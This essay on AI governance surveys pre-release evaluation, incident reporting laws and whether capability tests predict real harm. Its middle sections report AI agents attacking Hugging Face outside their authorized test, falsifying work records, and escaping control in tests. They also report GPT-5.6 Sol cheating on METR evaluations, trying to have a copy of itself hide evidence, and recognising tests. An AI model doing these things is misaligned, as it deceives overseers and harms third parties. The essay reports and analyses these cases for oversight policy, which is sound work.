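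Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could train models on published ones and attackers could learn from them. It is much harder to see why the rules for confidentiality or for choosing trusted partners should be secret too.

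The secrecy also makes errors harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the work, because they have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI companies. It also calls for published criteria for trusted partners. The government would still make the final decision. The additional step would take time, and the review lasts only 30 days.

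The Congressional Research Service lists three ways a voluntary review could fail: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also deals only with cyberattacks, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model for review.

Companies may feel less free to refuse than the order suggests. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that voluntary rules could become standard practice once most competitors follow them. The government can also apply pressure in other ways. In June 2026 it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 effectively off the market, and Forlini reports that the government worked with the company on security before the models became available again. That gives developers a good reason to volunteer for the next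 review. But export controls were a crude substitute for a gate, because Anthropic had no published threshold from which to learn in advance what would trigger them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests models for a wider set of national security risks. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards.

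The original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access both before and after public release, so its testers could in principle compare their predictions with what they found later. But the Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements didn't include every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests. Outsiders can't learn whether anyone has made such a comparison.

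The newest federal measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, relies on the companies to check themselves. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it on September 29, 2026. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks both, and a committee of independent directors reviews the audits and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

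At first the accord had no timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to hold the first committee meetings by the same date. The accord covers models before and after release, and its last layer provides a way to report bad news to people who can act on it. But this reporting is internal to the company, and the accord has no formal enforcement.

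### Binding duties in Europe and the states

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Article 55 requires them to evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, but the duties also apply to companies that don't sign it.

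Stein and colleagues cite two articles of the EU AI Act as examples of mandatory reporting after release. Article 72 requires providers to collect monitoring data and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, but both apply to AI systems for uses the act classifies as high-risk, such as hiring. A frontier model and a hiring program built on it can therefore fall under different reporting duties, which makes it harder to link an incident to the model responsible.

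California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. Before they release or substantially change a frontier model, they must publish a report on its abilities, its intended uses and the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. After release, they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the public is in immediate danger.

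The law also contains a version of marginal risk. A California State Assembly committee analysis says catastrophic risk excludes information that people could already get in a similar form from a public source "other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose model). A developer therefore can't excuse its model's dangerous answers by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same ones. This avoids the problem of a series of models that each add only a little risk.

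But SB 53 does not set a level of risk that would prevent a release, so the developer writes the test, sets the threshold and judges the result. The state can penalize the developer for breaking the rules it set for itself. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) says the law provides mainly "disclosure of intentions". An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited some releases and required audits, but the governor vetoed it.

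*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, defends this approach as a first step. SB 53 is meant to ease the evidence dilemma by informing later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies verify the companies' claims.

The Carnegie writers accept that the law is incomplete. They say California still needs better capacity to evaluate models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Their defense of SB 53 depends heavily on this second point, because a law meant to produce evidence has little value if companies don't have to report the informative events.

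New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. All three states define a critical safety incident in the same way, so a weakness in the definition affects all of them.

### Would companies have to report the Hugging Face attack?

The attack by OpenAI's agents in July is a useful test of that definition. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the company might have had no legal duty to report it.

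The definition has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The attack injured nobody, so only the fourth category could apply. It has three conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

- the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring;
- this happened outside an evaluation designed to produce such behavior;
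- it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the second condition was arguably met. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in what it believed was an isolated environment, and nothing suggested that it had designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about the first condition, because in July the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. In August, METR and Redwood Research found that some agents had falsified records of their work, which makes the first condition easier to meet.

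The third condition is the hardest to judge. The attack did little damage, and a company could plausibly argue that it was far from causing mass casualties. Others would reply that hundreds of agents cooperating in an unauthorized attack is the kind of evidence the condition describes. The definition doesn't settle the disagreement, and the developer is the first to decide whether to report.

The state needs a report to judge whether an incident reveals a serious danger, but the developer has to report only if the incident has already demonstrated one. Even then, Arnold and Llerena write, the laws require little more than the date and a short summary. A state official would not learn how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had or whether there had been earlier warnings.

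OpenAI voluntarily published a good deal in this case, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on November 16, alleging that it left out much more. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told the public about only 27 incidents of agents escaping its control in tests, but admitted to more than 80 when investigators asked. OpenAI told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

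No court has ruled on these claims, and the two figures may rest on different definitions of an incident. But if the figures are roughly right, the state learned of about three times as many incidents by investigating as the public did from voluntary disclosure. Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30. According to Xinhua, his suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which apply to businesses of every kind.

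Arnold and Llerena would make companies report whatever is most likely to change people's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and safeguard failures. The Hugging Face attack would qualify on all three grounds, although it caused no injuries and one of the models involved was never released.

A broader duty would produce many more reports, most of them about minor events. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company send a simple notice first and a full account after it has dealt with the incident. Less urgent cases could go into periodic reports, with the option of combining them anonymously. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments. Without such standards, a company that had to report only what its assessments found could easily avoid reporting by assessing less.

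The state would still need people who can tell an important report from a trivial one. The Carnegie report lists how to sort reports as one of the early choices that will shape California's system for years. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict what officials can share about companies' internal use of models. A state agency could therefore be unable to pass on a warning that federal security officials need.

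### Where the effort goes

Governments appear to be putting more work into tests than into learning from incidents. In the United States, CAISI alone has completed more than 40 evaluations, and the federal government worked with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 in July. No comparable federal program collects data on incidents. The state duties concern rare and serious events, so they provide little of the first two kinds of data that Stein and colleagues want, such as how many requests come from hospitals or which applications let a model operate other software.

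Harm monitoring is weak in other countries too. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed public information on 24 countries up to August 31, 2026, and found that at most seven (fewer than 30%) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Technical safety and evaluation was also among the weaker areas, so good testing does not explain the weak monitoring. Most countries had made more progress in setting up institutions than in either area.

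One reason may be that tests are easier to organize than monitoring. A testing agency can sign an agreement with five companies and examine a few models a year. An agency that wanted good harm data would need cooperation from hosts, application developers, banks, hospitals and police forces, and would have to protect the privacy of millions of users. Stein and colleagues suggest a cheap way to start, which is to have officials who already catalogue AI risks collect evidence of harm from public sources.

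### Getting incident data back to the gate

Even good incident reports would not change a threshold unless somebody had to act on them. In California, developers set the thresholds and the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports. SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks annually, but not to lower a threshold after an incident. The federal executive order directs agencies to "maintain" their classified tests, which leaves room for revisions, but it doesn't mention using data on harm. Because the tests are classified, the public won't know if the NSA revises its threshold after an attack.

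A developer can on its own connect incidents to its tests, because it controls the tests and knows about many of the incidents. But the changes it makes don't alter its competitors' thresholds.

California may connect the duties before and after release more closely. In November 2026 the state published recommendations it developed with four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, with independent testing throughout training, development and release. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and that more kinds of incident would count.

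Licensed auditors would do the testing and give regulators their full findings. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with" AI companies, which can decline to work with them again. Under the recommendations, the state would therefore consider assigning auditors to companies itself. This would also help with the feedback problem, because an auditor who didn't depend on the developer for work would have less reason to overlook misuse.

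The state could also order an immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate after each order, identify the lessons and update its safety guidance. If the state's standards and the auditors' tests then followed that guidance, an incident at one company could change the tests for every other company.

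As proposed, though, this duty to learn begins only after an emergency. The Hugging Face attack was over before OpenAI disclosed it, so it might not have led to a shutdown order or the investigation that follows one. Extending the duty to serious near misses would make the feedback much more useful, because near misses should be far more common than emergencies. The recommendations don't bind anyone until the legislature acts, and its members could not introduce new bills before December 7.

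## How well tests of ability predict harm

Incident data can correct a threshold only if test scores are related to harm. A test can overstate the danger when causing harm takes more than the skill it measures. For example, a model may be able to describe a laboratory technique that its user still can't carry out. A test can also understate the danger if testers fail to draw out everything the model can do, or if the model behaves differently in the test than in use.

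The same test can overestimate the risk from some users and underestimate it from others. For example, a biology quiz might overestimate how much a model would help a beginner and underestimate how much it would help a trained virologist.

### Beginners in a laboratory

By 2025, leading models were outscoring experts on written tests about laboratory procedures and troubleshooting, but much less was known about whether they could help someone do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment on this question up to then.

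Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no practical experience of the techniques involved. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI tools. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together model building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells.

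Participants received goals but no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the usual filters on dangerous answers.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to tell whether the models helped. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The results are compatible with models cutting a beginner's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by about two and a half.

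The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The tasks were harder than expected, so the trial lost much of its power to detect an effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, it would have needed more than 300 people in each group.

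Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks (the other two were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring genetic material) in a statistical model, an analysis that was not part of their original plan. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both 1 (no effect) and 2 (a doubling), so the trial doesn't show that the models helped, but it doesn't rule out a doubling either. It does make a tenfold increase very unlikely for beginners using these models.

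Some of the other measurements suggest a small benefit. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with models succeeded than of people without them. The group with models also grew cells successfully more often (68.8% compared with 55.3%, a gap that could be due to chance) and about six days sooner. An attacker isn't limited to eight weeks, so faster progress through the early steps could matter even if it made no difference to final success in the trial.

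The models did worse at helping people assemble DNA, because they often gave the wrong sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognize such errors. The written tests use questions that experts wrote in technical terms, and an expert can notice a bad answer and ask again. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. So the written tests probably overstated how much these models could help a beginner.

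The trial is much less informative about 2026 models. The newest models it included were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants did not receive until August 2025. Later models may get the DNA sequences right, and people may have become better at using AI models. GPT-6 Astra did well on questions about laboratory know-how, but the trial gives reason to doubt that such scores carry over to laboratory work. Only another trial could show whether they now do, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

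The trial isn't a worst case either, as its researchers point out. A trained biologist might get much more from the same models. But a real attacker would have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory and combine the separate steps into one project, none of which the participants had to do.

### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

Some tests count a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of several attempts. This measures ability, but harm also depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a single failure ends it, and a model completes each step 96% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds in about 27% of attempts (0.96³²). At 98% per step, it succeeds in about 52%, so a small improvement in per-step reliability can nearly double the number of completed attacks.

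How dangerous an unreliable model is depends on how much each failure sets the attacker back. A model that succeeds three times in ten has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If attempts take little time or money and nobody notices the failures, it is almost as dangerous as a model that never fails. If the first failure alerts a security team that shuts the attacker out, the chance stays at 30%. Someone building a biological weapon might lose months with each failure. The same test score can therefore understate the danger in one field and overstate it in another.

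Some testers now measure reliability directly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long a cybersecurity task can be, in human expert time, for a model to still complete it 80% of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 16 minutes. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were succeeding almost every time on even the longest tasks, which take experts up to 12 hours, so AISI couldn't tell at what length they would become unreliable. On self-contained tasks like these, there was little difference left between what the models could do and what they did reliably.

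Real projects contain many obstacles that self-contained tasks leave out. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) introduces CRUX, a project that tests AI agents on real-world tasks. In its first experiment, an agent had to publish an iPhone app in Apple's App Store. Besides writing the software, it had to sign the app digitally, post a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through Apple's review. The app is now available in the store.

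Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the model to limit what people can do with it. The CRUX result suggests that ordinary paperwork, at least, may not limit an agent much. But one published app shows only that an agent can succeed, and says little about how often it would. The project also recommends that testers:

- define what they are trying to measure;
- document human interventions;
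- analyze and release the logs;
- monitor the agent in real time;
- do a dry run first;
- report the cost.

Documenting interventions is especially important for judging risk. If a person had to step in several times for the agent to succeed, that success would be weak evidence of what the agent could do for a criminal without that person's skills.

Open-world tests correct overstatement well when the task is harmless. They are much harder to use for dangerous abilities, because testers cannot let an agent rob a real bank to see whether it succeeds. In the incidents of summer 2026, even tests in supposedly closed environments affected real people.

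### Three measurements of one model

An underestimate of a model's ability is harder to notice, because a low score looks the same whether the model lacks the ability or the testers failed to find it. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with 50% success. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the model's cheating.

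GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
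| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. If the threshold for release were 40 hours, the decision would depend on which scoring rule was used.

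METR usually counts an attempt as a failure if the model gets the answer by breaking into the test software. This makes sense for finding out whether the model can do the assigned work, but breaking in also shows a skill that is useful for cyberattacks, so the score can make the model look less dangerous than it is. METR relied on other test results and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated the model as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement.

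The cheating turned out to be more informative than the scores. The next month, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which was apparently also an attempt to cheat on a test. METR had already reported the cheating, and that OpenAI had told it about the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents. After July, that reassurance looks too strong, given how long OpenAI took to recognize what its agents were doing.

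Models can also recognize a test and behave better during it, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence than bad behavior. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment.

### What a failure cannot prove

Some of these problems would remain even with much better tests. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. A model that fails a test might still succeed with better tools, more training or a different approach.

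In one set of cybersecurity tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw, which greatly understated its ability. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse by people, because testers only need to find more of a model's abilities than attackers could. Testers can have an advantage if they work with versions of the model that never refuse requests, but they lose much of it if someone steals or publishes the weights. An AI acting on its own is a harder problem, since it might deliberately perform badly in tests or use abilities that no tester discovered. Tests that tempt it to misbehave can reveal a bad tendency but can't rule one out.

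They also doubt that tests can predict what the next model will do. Developers hope that an easier, related ability will appear before the dangerous one, giving them time to prepare. But the dangerous ability might follow before the next scheduled test, or both might appear together.

AISI has underestimated how quickly AI models would improve at cybersecurity. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and two new models then exceeded both trends. AISI later spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would be able to take it over. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra took it over on its first attempt.

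Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model had no success against fully hardened targets. In December 2026, however, AISI reported that Astra had taken over AISI's hardened network in every completed run. The targets differed, so both results can be correct, but anyone who treated Irregular's finding as the limit of Astra's abilities might have seriously underestimated the model.

Gates can still be useful because they can take this uncertainty into account, as OpenAI's did when the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. But it gets harder to rule anything out as models become more capable, so this approach might eventually restrict every new model.

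*Declare and Justify* (2024), an earlier paper by Barnett and Thiergart, proposed that regulators make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and halt development if they can't. One such assumption is that testers use as much computing power as an attacker would. In its time-horizon tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) per task to keep results comparable over the years. It allows 100 million in its larger simulations, and performance was still improving at that limit. Under the proposal, a developer who relied on the smaller budget would have to explain why an attacker couldn't afford the larger one.

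### Cyberattacks as a check on the tests

Cybersecurity is the best field for comparing tests with real harm, because the tests are detailed and attacks are common. AISI measures how well models carry out whole attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attack and defense.

| Range | Model | Month in 2026 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
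| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack six times, up from three. That increase could partly be luck. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get six or more about 18% of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second test, Cooling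 Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts, so the improvement was probably real.

AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The test networks had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say how it would do against a well-defended system.

Zero Energy provided part of the answer. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy's designers aimed for a secure network and left no deliberate route in. The models had to do original research to find one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 a run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

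Several features made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows security features, and the network had automatic protection but no human defenders. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. But the models had no internet connection, and more computing power or a skilled human partner might have helped them. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is true of the models' technical ability, but their success rate against a defended company could be lower than in the test.

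#### What happened outside the tests

Real attacks involving AI became prominent in the autumn. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) describes three:

- The European Commission detected an attack on October 22 and temporarily shut down several applications. It had restored most of them by November 19.
- Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its system for export permits on November 25 and had the system running again three days later.
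- An attack on the UK's welfare and pensions department forced some services offline in late November.

Officials said the attackers had used AI tools in the European and British cases and appeared to have used them in the Canadian one. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) adds that the EU's cybersecurity service reportedly found ARTEX in the attack on the Commission. ARTEX is an open-source program that uses a language model to run attacks largely on its own. Microsoft has also found hackers linked to China and North Korea using it.

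These events fit AISI's warning from April. Canadian officials said that many of the weaknesses used in such attacks are well known, and that AI helps attackers find and use them faster. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports a similar judgment from Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He said on November 3 that attackers could now exploit long-tolerated flaws on a much larger scale, though AI had not led to new ways to attack. The tests seem to have predicted the general direction of the harm. They also gave some idea of its form, since models could attack weakly defended networks months before these governments reported their breaches.

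The comparison supports little more than that. The public reports don't say which language model the attackers used. Developers had restricted access to the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and Astra, so the attackers may well have used a weaker model that anyone can download. If so, the strongest models' scores would be the wrong ones to compare with the harm. It's also unclear how much the AI helped, because skilled hackers might have broken in without it.

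Nobody knows how many similar attacks failed, or how many succeeded without the victims noticing. Three known breaches could come from ten attempts or 10,000, so a count of known breaches isn't enough to check a success rate measured in a cyber range.

The ranges also begin after the stage at which most real attackers get into a network. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of the incidents at large organizations in the NCSC's annual report began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, or flaws in public-facing applications or remote services. In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to the network, and the setup error in Zero Energy had a similar effect. AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network in the next version.

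The most important thing missing from AISI's tests is live defenders. The Commission and the Canadian government noticed their attackers and took systems offline, which no one did in the ranges. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh warning that the Zero Energy results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But many organizations have no such team, so the tests may be fairly realistic for them. Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

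There is some evidence that the skill carries over to real systems. AISI staff spent two weeks using several leading models to look for faults in a staging copy of the institute's own research platform, which runs in a defended cloud environment. They found several faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. An outsider would find this harder, because the staff were defenders who already understood the system.

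The cost of an attack may predict harm better than success rates do. In the fraud example, a test could not detect that criminals had tripled their attempts. But a fall in the typical cost of an attack from $429 to $168 suggests that attempts could become more common, and Horne's warning was about scale. Testers can measure that cost before release, although they would still have to learn how strongly attackers respond to it.

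### A study that could settle the question

An informative experiment would test the same attackers with and without people defending the network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) does part of this. It first tested an AI attacker on static practice networks, where the attacker compromised every machine. It then compared attackers on other networks with and without AI defenders, which ranged from one at a chokepoint to one on every machine. This comparison isolates the effect of an active defense, but AI defenders in a simulation may react quite differently from a company's own staff.

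A stronger study would test real organizations that had agreed to break-in attempts at unannounced times. Researchers would randomly assign each organization a team of moderately skilled testers with no model, an older model or a newer one. The organization's usual security staff would respond as they would to any attack. Before the study, model testers would publish predictions, based only on the models' cyber-range scores, of how many attacks would succeed, how soon the staff would notice and how much damage a real attacker could have done.

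An experiment comparing how often attacks succeed with an older and a newer model would have to be large. If 10% of attacks succeeded with the older model and 20% with the newer one, researchers would need about 200 organizations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to supervise every action closely, since agents have already gone beyond their instructions in much smaller tests.

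The study would then have to follow real attacks for a year or two. Insurers and police would report losses and, as far as possible, attempts. Companies that host models would help investigators identify which model the attackers had used. Researchers would repeat the comparison for several generations of models, because one correct prediction could be luck.

If the scores predicted both break-ins and losses, the case for basing release decisions on them would be strong. If they predicted break-ins but not losses, testing would still help warn defenders, but a fixed threshold for release would be hard to justify. If they predicted neither once real people were defending the networks, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right to rely mainly on what happens in use.

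For biological weapons, a larger laboratory trial of current models, with both trained biologists and beginners as participants, could show whether written tests predict success with a harmless virus. Researchers would still have to judge how well that success predicts an actual attack, because there are too few attacks to compare it with.

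## Whether data on harm can give warning in time

If test scores turn out to predict harm poorly, people will have to rely on data from use for warning. That works only if the data arrive while most of the damage can still be prevented.

### What a clean record can show

Regulators monitor drugs after approval because trials miss rare side effects, and a short calculation shows how much a clean trial can hide. Suppose a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, and a company tries its drug on 3,000 people. Each participant has a 0.9999 chance of escaping the side effect, so the chance that all of them escape is

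0.9999^3,000 ≈ 0.74.

The trial would show no sign of the problem about three times out of four. The company would need about 30,000 participants for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If a million patients take the drug after its approval, about 100 will suffer the side effect. Doctors who report the first ten cases may protect many of the others.

The same reasoning applies to AI releases. Suppose, purely for illustration, that developers have released 40 frontier models and none has caused a catastrophe. If every release carries the same independent risk p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^40. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

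(1 − p)^40 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072.

The clean record is therefore compatible with any risk from zero to about 7% per release. That range is too wide to be reassuring. At 7.2% per release, the next ten releases would have about a 53% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, while at 0.1% they would have a 1% chance. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 releases without a catastrophe.

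Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that all 40 releases were equally dangerous. A drug stays the same after its trial, but each generation of models can do things the previous one could not. If only the latest five models were able to help cause a catastrophe, the other 35 provide no evidence about the danger, and the ceiling based on five releases is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. The newest models have also had the least time to cause harm, since someone may still be preparing an attack with a model released last month. However, better defenses could make the next release safer than the record suggests.

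The comparison with drugs also fails because side effects harm patients one at a time, so the early cases provide a warning for everyone else. The first engineered pandemic, however, may already be a catastrophe. Monitoring can give warning of such a pandemic only through surrogate metrics, such as near misses or attempts to prepare an attack.

### What reaches the AI Incident Database

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, a public collection of real-world AI failures and harms. Narayanan and Kapoor call it valuable in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, but it depends on news reports. In February 2024, the case of an employee who transferred $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues made headlines around the world. A thousand frauds of $25,000 each would cost as much, but most of them might never appear in the news.

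Reported AI incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to figures from the Stanford AI Index, an annual report on the field, cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026). Williams and Scurrell consider these figures severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and reporting laws cover only grave cases.

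The totals are probably too low, but the trend is harder to interpret. The number of reported incidents grew 2.4-fold in two years. If people used AI three times as much by the end of that period, the rate of harm per use fell. If journalists became twice as likely to report an incident, the actual number of incidents rose by only about 20%. The counts alone are not enough to distinguish these possibilities from a real surge in harm.

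Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the database to study whether companies' duties after release leave any trace when a system fails. They selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 out of 1,365 records, leaving out deliberate misuse, scams and misinformation. They used automated keyword searches and the database's labels to compare each incident with nine provisions: two from the EU AI Act, two from the EU's data protection law and five from a voluntary framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They counted words such as "recall" and "shutdown" as evidence that a company had withdrawn its system.

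Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest. In 77.1% of cases, Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Companies suspended, recalled or removed the system in 57.5% of cases, but typically only after the harm had occurred and outsiders had pressured them.

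These figures don't show that companies broke the law in three quarters of the cases, because the EU adopted the act only in June 2024, after many of the incidents, and a company may monitor its system without any journalist mentioning it. Mumtaz and colleagues say their coding is no substitute for a legal judgment.

The 5% figure also probably underestimates how often companies catch their own failures, because journalists don't hear about faults that a company finds and fixes quietly. If companies had quietly fixed just 432 other failures during those years, they would have caught half of the total. Nobody knows even roughly how many they fixed this way.

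Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on comparing internally detected incidents with the others. They rated 87.5% of the first group as at least partly compliant with the EU monitoring rule, and 5.3% of the second. They warn that the first group is small and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general. More fundamentally, they counted how an incident was detected as one of the signs of compliance, so internally detected incidents were almost bound to score higher. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether monitoring improves anything else.

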